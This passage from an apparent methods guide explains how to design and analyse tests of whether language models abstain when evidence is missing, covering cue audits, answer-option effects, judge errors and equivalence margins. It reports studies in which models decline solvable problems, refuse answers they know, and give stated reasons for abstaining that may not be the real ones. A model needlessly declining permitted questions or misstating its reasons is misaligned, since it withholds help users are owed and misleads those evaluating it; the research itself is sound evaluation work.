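The last column comes from the leading or standard systems of the time. On the two natural datasets, a system could achieve more than half of the improvement over always giving the more common label without reading the article, compared with less than a third on SQuAD 2.0.

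Asai and Choi looked at 50 Natural Questions items that both the question-only classifier and the full system had judged correctly. About a third were very vague or not really questions, such as a song title followed by the singer's name. Others asked "which of the following" without listing any options, or asked for a list, such as the top ten air defense systems. Such items can't show that a model abstains because the evidence is missing, although abstaining on them may be sensible, since people do type such things into search engines.

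SQuAD 2.0 did better because of how its builders commissioned the questions. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) told writers to ask questions that stayed on the paragraph's subject and for which the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. They also showed the writers answerable questions to imitate. The best system they trained scored 67.6 out of 100 on the resulting dataset, compared with 83.0 when the unanswerable items paired a question with another paragraph from the same article, and 89.6 when a program had swapped words in the question. The time of day in Mr Hale's filler sentence serves the same purpose as their plausible wrong answers. Still, 63% is well above chance, so even these writers left some cues in the wording.

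### What audits in 2026 found

Newer datasets can also contain give-away cues. RepLiQA's questions are about fictional documents, so models can't answer them from memory. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could still use the wording of the questions alone to predict which were answerable, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.982. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen answerable question higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

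A second classifier used only the number of words in the question and the passage. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on answerable and unanswerable items, was 95.3%.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, ran a classifier based on word frequencies on several well-known datasets. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, which include questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" The builders of both datasets took their answerable questions from factual quizzes and obtained the unanswerable ones separately, so the classifier only had to recognise the genre. When trained on one dataset, it still scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so a model that does well on both has not passed two independent tests.

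The crudest cue is an empty passage. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that, in a competition on answering questions in conversation, all 97 unanswerable questions in one evaluation set came with an empty passage. A program that replied "I don't know" whenever the passage was blank would have got them all right.

### Running the audit

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of pairs of true and false answers. Testers can adapt it to answerable and unanswerable items with few changes.

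A family is every item built from the same passage, with all its names and both versions of the evidence. The whole family should go into either the training set or the test set, because splitting it can make the classifier's score too high or too low. Items that share both their wording and their label make the score too high, because the classifier can recognise the passage without finding any general cue. The score is too low when twins have opposite labels. For example, a classifier that has learned that a passage about Mr Hale's sore knee is answerable gives the same label to its twin and is wrong.

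Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets may explain an odd result from Kamiński and colleagues. On SUM, a set of mathematics problems in closely matched pairs, their word-frequency classifier had an AUC of 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They balanced the two sets by label but apparently did not keep the pairs together. A score this low does not rule out give-away cues, since the split could mask a real one.

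**Fit several baselines.** Each one can find a different kind of cue.

| What the baseline sees | A cue it could find in items like Mr Hale's |
|---|---|
| The question | Questions about times are usually answerable, questions about places are not |
| The name | Only the invented drugs lack a recorded time |
| The passage | The fillers keep mentioning relatives |
| Lengths, token counts, word frequency and surprise | The fillers are slightly longer |
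| The number of words shared by question and passage | "Dose" or "take" turns up more often near the answer |

It is worth trying both a simple word-count classifier and a small language model on the text, because they notice different things.

The passage baseline needs care because the passage includes the evidence. A classifier might learn that "he took it at" goes with answerable items, which is a real difference between the items and not a fault in the writing. The tester can avoid this by asking the same two questions about both versions of a passage. Suppose both versions mention that Mr Hale had a dose and that his daughter rang, but one gives only the time of the dose and the other only the time of the call. If the tester asks for both times in each version, every passage answers one question and not the other, so neither the passage nor the question reveals the label on its own.

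Words shared with the question can still reveal the deciding sentence. The word "took" appears in the question about when Mr Hale took his dose and in the deciding sentence, but not in the filler. Changing the filler to "his daughter took a call at 2.40 pm" removes that clue.

**The AUC should come with an interval**, computed by resampling whole families because items in the same family are not independent. For TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness with 790 pairs of answers, Namjoo and colleagues found an AUC of 0.715 (95% interval 0.691 to 0.740). On a subset of only 51 pairs that had already been through their cleaning process, the AUC was 0.485 and the interval was much wider, from 0.393 to 0.591, so a tester with fifty families could easily miss a modest cue.

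Plain accuracy is harder to interpret when the labels are unbalanced. In the part of RepLiQA that Zhang and colleagues used for evaluation, about 80% of the questions were answerable, so a program that labeled every question answerable would have been about 80% accurate.

Testers can find which feature gives the answer away by removing features and seeing how much the AUC falls. The TruthfulQA audit used only six features of each answer: how many negative words it had, whether it opened with one, how much it hedged, its length, its average word length and how often it repeated words. Leaving out the count of negative words reduced the AUC from 0.715 to 0.641, and leaving out both negation features reduced it to 0.592. Leaving out only the opening-word feature made almost no difference, presumably because the count already captured it. Testers should therefore remove related features together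 as well as one at a time.

Sometimes the give-away cue is obvious, as with answer length in HaluEval QA. This benchmark pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones, and the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the accurate ones. The six features separated the two kinds of answer with an AUC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA, so it has the same problem.

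Items with give-away cues can be repaired and checked again. Namjoo and colleagues repaired TruthfulQA by deleting pairs. Their program repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the pattern and refitted the classifier, until the AUC fell to 0.53 or below. It then restored any pair that did not push the AUC above 0.53. This left 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528 (0.503 to 0.557).

A tester with a few dozen handwritten passages can't easily spare 40% of the items, so rewriting them is usually better than dropping them. Someone then has to check again that the answer is present or absent as intended.

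The final audit should use new families and, ideally, a baseline that was not used in the repairs. Otherwise the tester may have removed only the cues that one classifier can detect. Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA with AFLite, an older method that deletes the pairs easiest for a different kind of classifier. The six features still separated the remaining answers with an AUC of about 0.60.

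### Unused cues and undetected ones

A baseline can find a cue that the tested model does not use, or even cannot use. Kamiński and colleagues built conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time, and they labelled each point in the conversation unanswerable until the user had said enough. A message's position, as a fraction of the conversation's length, predicted its label with an AUC of 0.934. But a model partway through a conversation has no access to the number of messages still to come, so it could not have used this cue directly.

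Baselines also have an advantage over the tested model because they learn from the benchmark's labels. A model that has never seen those labels has no particular reason to associate daughters with missing evidence.

Reversing a cue tests whether it matters. Namjoo and colleagues had a model write 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the surface features typical of TruthfulQA's true ones. They then tested classifiers built on nine language models and trained on TruthfulQA. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 27% of the time after training on the full dataset, compared with 45% after training on the cleaned one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 59% and 57%. The same cue was available to both classifiers, but it seems to have affected the Llama one far more.

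Testers can similarly add the suspect cue to answerable items in an abstention test, as the exposure control does with invented names. For example, if fillers often mention a daughter, the tester can add a daughter to passages that give the time of the dose. If the model then declines to answer more often, it is reacting to the mention of a daughter.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed baseline as proof that the items are free of cues. On SQuAD 2.0, the simple text classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tried had a balanced accuracy of only 50.6% to 54.3%, which looks close to guessing, but Asai and Choi's question-only BERT model had reached 63% on the same dataset. BERT can represent more than word counts, and it may have had more examples to learn from. A tester who had run only the simple classifiers would have underestimated the cues.

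Namjoo and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues' warning that partial-input baselines can miss patterns that appear only in the full input. The word "took" in Mr Hale's items is one such pattern, because a classifier can use it as a clue only by comparing the question with the passage. The audit has the same weakness as a synthetic negative control built from recorded variables, which cannot reveal bias from unrecorded ones.

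### Invented options in multiple-choice items

The options in a multiple-choice item can give away the answer. Suppose a tester checks whether a model knows what allopurinol is for by asking which of four drugs treats gout. If the other three drugs are invented, the model can pick allopurinol simply because it is the only familiar name.

Give-away cues would undermine the use of several multiple-choice questions to check whether a model knows a rare fact. If the model can rule out two of the four options in each question by their form, its chance of guessing three answers correctly in a row is one in eight instead of one in 64. If it can rule out all three wrong options, it will always pass, even if it doesn't know the fact.

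In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in which models chose which of four words matched a definition. In one control, they replaced the correct word with an invented one and kept three wrong but real words. In English, two Qwen models consistently chose the invented word for 30% and 39% of the items, while two Llama models did so for only 7% and 12%. A model with no preference would be expected to choose it for about a quarter of the items at most.

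The Qwen models may have chosen the invented word by elimination, because the familiar words did not fit. The Llama models may have avoided it because of its form, or the definition may have drawn them to one of the familiar words. An invented option can therefore be a lure or a giveaway, so the tester can't assume it is neutral.

To remove invented forms from the comparison, Xia and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a real word that nearly fit the definition and kept the same three wrong options. The models consistently chose this substitute for 29% to 41% of the English items. With the correct answer restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute, so guessing from the definition could explain some of their success but probably not all.

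The wrong options also need to be hard to dismiss on other grounds. Among the English words that the models could not produce, they recognised 11.2 for every one they did not. When Xia and colleagues rebuilt the wrong options from words closer to the definition, the ratio fell to 5.7.

For an abstention test, the simplest remedy is to draw all the options from one source. The gout question should use four real drugs that are about equally common, with the wrong ones treating related conditions. If a passage supplies the answer, all four names can be invented, as long as the same program generates them. The tester can then train a baseline to pick the correct option from the four names alone, without the question or the passage. It should be right about 25% of the time.

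## Wording the questions and scoring the replies

Items with no give-away cues can still produce misleading abstention rates, because the test's format also affects how a model replies. For example, if the test lists "Unknown" as an answer option, a model may choose it for questions it could have answered. A grader can also distort the rates by mistaking some answers for abstentions.

### Adding an "Unknown" option

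In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding an answer option. They first posted the study in July 2025 and have since rerun it on newer models. They gave three small commercial models logic problems, each with some facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. Five hundred problems came from FLD, a set of computer-generated proofs, and 500 from FOLIO, whose premises people wrote in ordinary English. Half the conclusions were true and half false. They then repeated the test with a third option, "Unknown" ("Uncertain" for FOLIO).

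| Problems | Model | Correct without the option | Correct with it | Chose the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| FLD | GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| FLD | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| FOLIO | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| FOLIO | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

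On average, the models chose the new option for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Adding "Unknown" to 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests had little effect, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any test.

On 600 other problems, whose facts left the conclusion open, the models chose the option 85.1% of the time, so they were not choosing it blindly. Their false abstention rate was about a third. The difference between the two rates, their evidence-sensitivity, was about 51 points.

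To find out whether the models could have solved the problems they declined, Ling and colleagues asked them to try again without the option. They were right 66.1% of the time. If a model either knows the answer or guesses with a 50% chance of success, the share k that it knew satisfies

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.661, so k = 0.32

Ling and colleagues call 32% a lower bound, but they told the models that the answer could be worked out and that they should avoid mistakes, which may have helped. The main results suggest a lower figure. Accuracy fell 57% as much as abstention rose (19.8 ÷ 34.5). If the option to abstain changed nothing else, the models had originally been right on about 57% of the problems they later declined, which makes k about 15%. Many of these abstentions may have been sensible, since the model would otherwise have been close to guessing.

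The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues used copies running on a partner company's servers, which they say performed very differently from the public versions. They also found that training Google's Gemma 4 models to follow instructions raised abstention in the two smaller sizes but had little effect in the two larger ones.

### Does "Triangular" work as a negative control?

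Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" (a shade of blue). This changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and by 2.5 on average. They concluded that the models were responding to the presence of an extra option, not its meaning.

This argument uses the choice of "Triangular" as a negative control outcome. Missing evidence is a reason to choose "Unknown" but not to call a conclusion triangular. Any general tendency to choose a third option should affect how often models choose either word. If they choose the two words equally often, that tendency could explain both choices.

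The control needed a word that did not express uncertainty, but "Triangular" probably did. A model in the study wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The prompt still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" before listing True, False and the odd word, so the odd word naturally matched "undetermined". If so, the control was not null, and the result mainly shows that models can work out what a strange label stands for.

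The prompt also complicates the main comparison. When Ling and colleagues left out the third option, they also changed the question, asking only whether the conclusion was "true or false". In the multiple-choice tests they changed only the list of options, which may be one reason the effect was much smaller there.

Three further tests would help to separate the explanations:

1. Offer "Triangular" on problems that really have no answer. If it stands for uncertainty, models should choose it far more often there, perhaps around 85% of the time. If they are only drawn to a third option, the rate should stay near a third. Ling and colleagues report results on these problems only for the ordinary wording.
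2. Offer "Unknown" and "Triangular" together. Models that use "Triangular" as a stand-in should abandon it.
3. Add "Triangular" but ask only whether the conclusion is true or false.

### Open replies or fixed options

Fixed options make replies easy to grade, but they also make the option to abstain explicit. Open replies are closer to ordinary use and can include a reason, but someone has to interpret them.

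The format of the questions can change how sensitive to evidence a model appears. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about long passages, after removing the correct answers to two questions in every five. In one version, each question had its own options, including "none of these". In the other, five questions shared one pool of options, which did not include "none", though the instructions allowed that reply.

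With the pool, Qwen3-32B declined 0.7% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. With the printed option, it declined 47.8% of the unanswerable questions and 10.9% of the answerable ones, so the gap between the two rates grew from under 1 point to 37. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap was 63 points with the pool and 72 with the printed option. The pool also made the task harder by adding many more options, so the printed option may not explain the whole difference.

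A tester who uses fixed options should keep the number of options constant. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* replaced each missing answer with another wrong one and shuffled the order, so neither the length of the list nor the position of the abstention option showed that an answer was missing.

Open replies are better for the items about Mr Hale because the answer is a time of day, which a simple program can usually recognise.

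### Permission to decline

A test that doesn't mention abstention measures whether a model abstains on its own, but the model may answer as if guessing were welcome, as it is in many exams. Explicit permission to abstain removes this ambiguity but can also make the model decline too often.

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) always offered "I don't know" as an option and varied how strongly they urged models to use it. The table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on questions about South Indian classical music. The abstention rates for answerable questions follow from the overall rates and the rates for unanswerable questions, since each kind made up half of the test.

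| Instruction | Declined answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 33% | 25 points |
| Wrong answers have bad consequences | 17% | 51% | 34 points |
| A more extreme warning | about 31% | 62% | about 31 points |

The milder warning widened the gap. The extreme one raised abstention on both kinds of question without widening it further.

The reason given for abstaining matters too. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and allowed models to reply "ABSTAIN". They then measured how often each model chose a wrong option on questions it had consistently solved with the correct option present. Gemini 3.0 Flash did so 31.2% of the time when told only that wrong answers would lose points. Adding that it should abstain if uncertain made no real difference (32.5%),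 but telling it to abstain if no option was correct reduced the rate to 9.1%. Changing the stated penalty from half a point to two points changed each model's rate by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

A model that has solved the problem may not treat an instruction about uncertainty as relevant, because its difficulty is with the options. The permission to abstain should therefore match how the evidence is missing. For the Mr Hale example, a suitable sentence is "If the passage does not give the answer, say so." This sentence tells the model what to look for, so the result measures how well the model checks when asked. The tester should also include a version without it.

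### Presupposing that something exists

The question "What is the usual dose of brastovexin?" presupposes that the drug exists, while "Is there a drug called brastovexin?" does not. In Jung and Gonen's tests, models made twice as many errors when asked what an invented name meant as when asked whether the thing existed.

A question that presupposes the drug exists is usually a more useful test than one that asks whether it exists, because someone who has misread a label will ask about the dose without wondering whether the drug is real. Asking whether the drug exists can show whether a model recognises the problem when prompted to check. But "no" is then a correct answer, not an abstention, and a model that always said "no" would get full marks unless the test also included rare real drugs. The tester should ask the two questions in separate conversations, since asking about existence first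 would hint that the drug might not be real.

When the model is given a text, the matching pair of questions is "At what time did Mr Hale take his dose?" and "Does the passage state when Mr Hale took his dose?"

### Search tools

Many people use models that can search the web, so testing with search on is more realistic, but the tester has much better control over the evidence with search off.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* compared nine models with and without search. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered average abstention on unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by an average of 2.5 points. Search also roughly doubled the computation used per correct reply.

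In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) show how to remove evidence from a search tool, using a private index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For the unanswerable version of each question, they deleted the articles that supplied the answer and any other passage containing it. The tool still returned its usual number of passages, so the number of results did not reveal the deletion.

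Their results also suggest that giving a model permission to abstain can suppress mostly correct answers. On 257 questions from Natural Questions with the evidence deleted, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 0.4% of the time, rising to 21.4% when they instructed it to reply "unknown" without supporting evidence. Wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%, while correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. Questions about private facts, such as when Mr Hale took his dose, avoid this problem because the model can't answer them from memory.

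The search tool's message is also part of the wording. Qwen3-32B's abstention rate was 21.4% when the tool returned irrelevant passages and 99.6% on the same questions when the tool reported that it had found nothing reliable. If a tester's search tool returns such a message only for invented names, the message could cause abstentions that the tester attributes to the names.

### Crossing the wording with the evidence

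Each wording should appear in all four cells of the two-by-two design. Suppose permission to decline raises abstention by 20 points. If the rise appears in every cell, permission has only made the model more cautious. If it appears mainly where the evidence is missing, permission has made the model more sensitive to evidence. If it appears mainly for invented names, permission has made the model more likely to abstain when a name is odd.

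*Knowing When to Abstain* used a partial version of this design, varying whether medical questions included an abstention option and whether key details were removed. It reported that adding the option increased models' uncertainty much more than removing the details did. It measured uncertainty by the number of options a model could not rule out, so some of the increase may arise because the abstention option adds one more to the list.

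Every two-way choice doubles the number of cells. The table assumes 100 item sets, three replies per item, and 100 hand-checked replies in each cell with open replies.

| Design | Cells | Replies | Hand-checked replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and name | 4 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Adding permission or silence | 8 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Adding open or fixed replies | 16 | 4,800 | 800 |
| Adding search on or off | 32 | 9,600 | 1,600 |
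| Adding the two question forms | 64 | 19,200 | 3,200 |

The fixed replies don't have to be checked by hand, but someone has to write plausible wrong options for them. Search requires a private index, and each search makes the reply more expensive.

A sensible compromise is to run the full eight-cell design and vary the other choices one at a time on fewer items. This will miss some combined effects, such as permission working only when search is on, but few claims about abstention depend on them.

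### Sorting the replies

A single label for abstention groups together replies that may have different causes. The examples below are all replies to a question about when Mr Hale took his brastovexin, using the passage that leaves out the answer.

| Reply | Label | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| "The passage doesn't give the time." | Lack of evidence | Abstention |
| "There is no drug called brastovexin." | Premise correction | Separately |
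| "Which day do you mean?" | Request for context | Separately |
| "His daughter rang at 2.40 pm." | Answer to another question | Not an abstention |
| "I can't discuss anyone's medication." | Safety refusal | Separately |
| "It isn't stated, but probably 2.40 pm." | Abstention followed by a guess | Separately |
| "2.40 pm." | Answer | Not an abstention |

Wen and colleagues divide these replies differently. They count refuting the question as abstention, but treat ignoring or reframing it as a failure to follow instructions. The tester should calculate the main result with the narrow definition and again with all the separate categories included. If the two results differ, the counts for each label will show why. For instance, an odd drug name might increase safety refusals but not statements that the evidence is missing.

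It helps to label what a reply does before labelling the reason it gives. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,200 replies to harmful requests, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply. It then sorted the refusals by whether the model cited a lack of ability, cited its developer's rules or ethics, or gave no reason.

A model's stated reason for abstaining may not be the real one. Ling and colleagues asked their models why they had chosen "Unknown" for solvable problems, and offered two explanations. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models chose the explanation that the problem was unanswerable over the one that they had found it too hard. The labels therefore describe only the replies, and identifying the cause of an abstention requires comparing cells.

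### Checking the judge in each condition

Testers often use another language model to label open replies. If this judge makes more mistakes with invented names, it can create the effect the test is meant to detect, as unequal recording errors do in studies of parents who smoke.

Suppose that the passage gives the time and the model declines 5% of the questions, whichever drug they mention. When it answers about brastovexin, it often adds a remark, as in "2.40 pm, though I don't recognise this drug". The judge correctly labels 95% of real abstentions for both names. But it mistakes 12% of the answers about brastovexin for abstentions, compared with 2% of those about paracetamol. If a is the true abstention rate, s the share of abstentions that the judge detects, and f the share of answers that it mislabels, the measured rate is

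p = a × s + (1 − a) × f

paracetamol: 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.65%

brastovexin: 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 12% = 16.15%

The name seems to raise abstention by 9.5 points, although its true effect is zero.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from replies that people have labelled, then using them to correct the score. Rearranging the formula gives

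a = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

The tester has to estimate the error rates separately for each condition. Pooling the two names here would give an average f of 7%.

| Correction | Paracetamol | Brastovexin | Apparent effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65% | 16.15% | 9.5 points |
| Pooled error rates | −0.4% | 10.4% | 10.8 points |
| Separate error rates | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 points |

The pooled correction makes the false effect slightly larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case, from a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting those labels with error rates shared by both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate rates for each model in the same formula gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8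 points, which is too wide to show which model was better. The judge was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers, so no correction could do much to improve the estimate.

Even with a good judge, estimating separate error rates requires a lot of hand-labelling. With 100 labelled answers, an f of 12% is uncertain by about plus or minus 6 points, and the corrected abstention rate by slightly more, which is too imprecise to detect a five-point effect of the name. Making the judge's task easier takes less work. A program can first pick out replies that give only the right time. In the remaining replies, the tester can replace both drug names with "the drug" before the judge or the human labellers read them. Remarks about not recognising the drug will remain, so the labelling instructions should say that an answer with such a remark still counts as an answer.

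Human checkers should label a random sample from every cell, whereas the main check by Jung and Gonen covered only invented names. Overall agreement can be misleading when a label is rare. If a model abstains on 5% of the items in a cell, a judge that never detects an abstention will still agree with people 95% of the time. The tester should therefore report s and f for each cell, with intervals.

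Judges sometimes refuse to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test and another declined none of them. If a judge refuses more often when a reply mentions an unfamiliar drug, dropping those replies will bias the comparison between names. The tester can instead calculate the result twice, first counting the missing verdicts so that the effect of the name is as large as possible, then so that it is as small as possible.

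## Analysing the results and setting a decision rule

After a test, the tester uses the labels on all the replies to reach a verdict, applying the numbers chosen beforehand to define what counts as "much" and "little".

### The estimates

The evidence is present in *a* and *b* and missing in *c* and *d*, and the name is invented in *b* and *d*. The tester should report the two evidence effects (*c* − *a* and *d* − *b*), the two cue effects (*b* − *a* and *d* − *c*), their interaction and the false abstention rates (*a* and *b*).

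The tester calculates the effects within each matched set and then averages them. Suppose a model replies three times to each of the four items about Mr Hale and abstains 0, 1, 3 and 2 times on *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The evidence effect is then 100 percentage points for paracetamol and 33 for brastovexin. The cue effect is 33 with the evidence and −33 without it.

If every set is complete, the averages equal the differences between the overall rates, so matching does not change the estimates. It usually makes them more precise, because a confusing passage tends to raise abstention in all four versions and the increase cancels out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between AI models and versions compressed to run more cheaply. A typical matched comparison needed about a quarter as many items as one that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated.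 If a reply is missing, the tester should leave out the whole set and report which cell the reply was missing from.

### Resampling by family

As in the audit for give-away cues, the intervals should come from resampling whole families:

1. Draw families at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original test. Each one brings all its items and replies.
2. Recalculate every estimate.
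3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the results for each estimate is its 90% interval.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how context and wording affect which facts models can recall, resamples whole questions 10,000 times. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six paraphrases of most questions and resampled the questions rather than the individual paraphrases. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing models, recommends the same treatment for items that share a passage and for repeated answers to one question.

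Ignoring families can greatly overstate how much information the data carry. Suppose 400 pairs of items come from 50 passages, with eight pairs each, and results from the same passage have a correlation of 0.1. The 400 pairs then carry about as much information as 400 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.1) ≈ 235 independent pairs.

A small set of invented names can also skew the result. If all 50 passages use the same eight names, one that happens to resemble a banned substance could produce much of the cue effect. To account for this, the tester can repeat the procedure with names in place of families and use the wider of the two intervals.

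A regression model can handle passages and names together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the usual paired estimate is a special case of such a model, and that the family-based estimate is too, under an extra assumption about matching. But resampling is easier to explain and gives results directly in percentage points.

### Why "no significant effect" proves little

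Suppose the tester compares *a* with *b* on 50 pairs, using one reply per item, and the model declines exactly one twin in four of the pairs (8%). If it declines only the brastovexin version in two of those pairs and only the paracetamol version in the other two, the estimated cue effect is zero, and the result will not be significant on any test.

When the effect is small and the pairs are independent, the 90% interval is roughly

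estimated effect ± 1.645 × √(disagreement rate ÷ number of pairs)

50 pairs: 1.645 × √(0.08 ÷ 50) = 0.066, or 6.6 points

400 pairs: 1.645 × √(0.08 ÷ 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

The 50 pairs are therefore compatible with an invented name raising or lowering abstention by 6 points. The tester has not found an effect, but this does not show that any effect is negligible.

To show that the cue's effect is negligible, the tester needs an equivalence margin, the largest effect that still counts as negligible. The effect passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because this check amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end. With a margin of 5 points and 50 pairs, the effect cannot pass even if the estimate is exactly zero. With 400 pairs, any estimate within 2.7 points of zero will pass.

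| Pairs | Half-width if twins disagree in 8% of pairs | Half-width if they disagree in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 10.4 points |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 200 | 3.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 800 | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |

The 20% column is probably more accurate for *c* and *d*, where a model abstains on some items and guesses on others. A test large enough for the answerable twins may therefore be too small for the unanswerable ones.

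An estimate can miss zero by luck, so the tester needs some room to spare. For an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, the formula is

pairs needed = disagreement rate × ((1.645 + 1.28) ÷ margin)²

which gives about 274 pairs for the 8% case and 685 for the 20% case. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives 198 pairs for the 8% case but only about a 60% chance of passing. The interval can stick out at either end, so each end may use up only half of the permitted 20% of failures. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs.

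The formula fails when the twins never disagree, which is quite likely on easy answerable items, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Resampling has the same problem. A true disagreement rate of up to 5.8% could plausibly produce 50 pairs with no disagreement, so a 5-point effect is still possible. Ruling out an effect of that size takes at least 59 pairs with no disagreement.

Some disagreement between twins is unrelated to names, because models often reply differently when asked the same thing twice. Kaplan therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples of replies from the same unchanged model. The difference should be zero, and its scatter shows how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan cites a study of OpenAI models from 2023 in which the same version gave different replies 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If repeating the paracetamol item produces different replies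 in 7% of pairs, an 8% disagreement rate between twins is almost all noise.

The two directions of disagreement are also worth reporting separately. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed models differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. A cue effect of zero could similarly result from some names raising abstention and others lowering it.

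### Choosing the margin

The margin must be based on the purpose of the test. If evidence has an effect of 70 points on a model, a tester might accept a margin of 5 points for claiming that names "make little difference" to it. But a hospital that deals with rare drugs every day might find 5 extra refusals per hundred questions too many.

The margin also depends on how strongly the control reflects the bias in the main comparison. If an odd name affects a model half as much after a passage as in a bare question, a 5-point margin in the passage test allows a 10-point effect in the bare question.

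The result of an equivalence test can depend heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of language-model design, compared ten pairs of designs by their prediction error. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. As a check, the study included a design that was better by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). This design correctly failed the equivalence test at a margin of 0.03, but it would have passed at 0.05. A similar check for an abstention test is to run the equivalence procedure on a model known to respond to evidence. If the model's evidence effect passes as negligible, the margin is too wide.

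A margin chosen after seeing the results supports a weaker conclusion than one chosen beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each of its results would have passed, and treats it only as a bound on the effects the data rule out. One result had an estimate near zero (−0.082 standard deviations) but a bound of 0.427, so the paper calls it inconclusive.

An effect can also be statistically significant but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four of 12 models. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. Under a decision rule, such effects should count as negligible, as long as the tester fixed the margin beforehand.

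### Judging the evidence effect against many controls

So far each control has tested one suspected cue. Empirical calibration uses many controls to estimate how large a spurious effect a study tends to produce. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues developed it for drug safety in *Interpreting observational studies* (2014).

Researchers repeated two published studies with new data. One linked the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury, and the other linked antidepressants, including sertraline, to bleeding in the upper gut. They then ran the same analyses on drugs not believed to cause these harms, as negative controls. They chose 37 controls for liver injury and 67 for bleeding, of which 34 and 46 had enough data. About 5% of these should have been significant by chance, but 50% of the liver injury controls and 72% of the bleeding controls were.

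Sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 (p < 0.001), but the control drugs in that analysis averaged about 2.5, so sertraline looked no worse than drugs assumed to be harmless. After calibration against those controls, its p-value was 0.71. Isoniazid's odds ratio of 4.0 was high compared with its own controls and remained significant after calibration (p = 0.01).

The method assumes that the biases of the controls follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the bias in the main result comes from the same distribution. For a main estimate y with standard error s, the test statistic is

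z = (y − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²)

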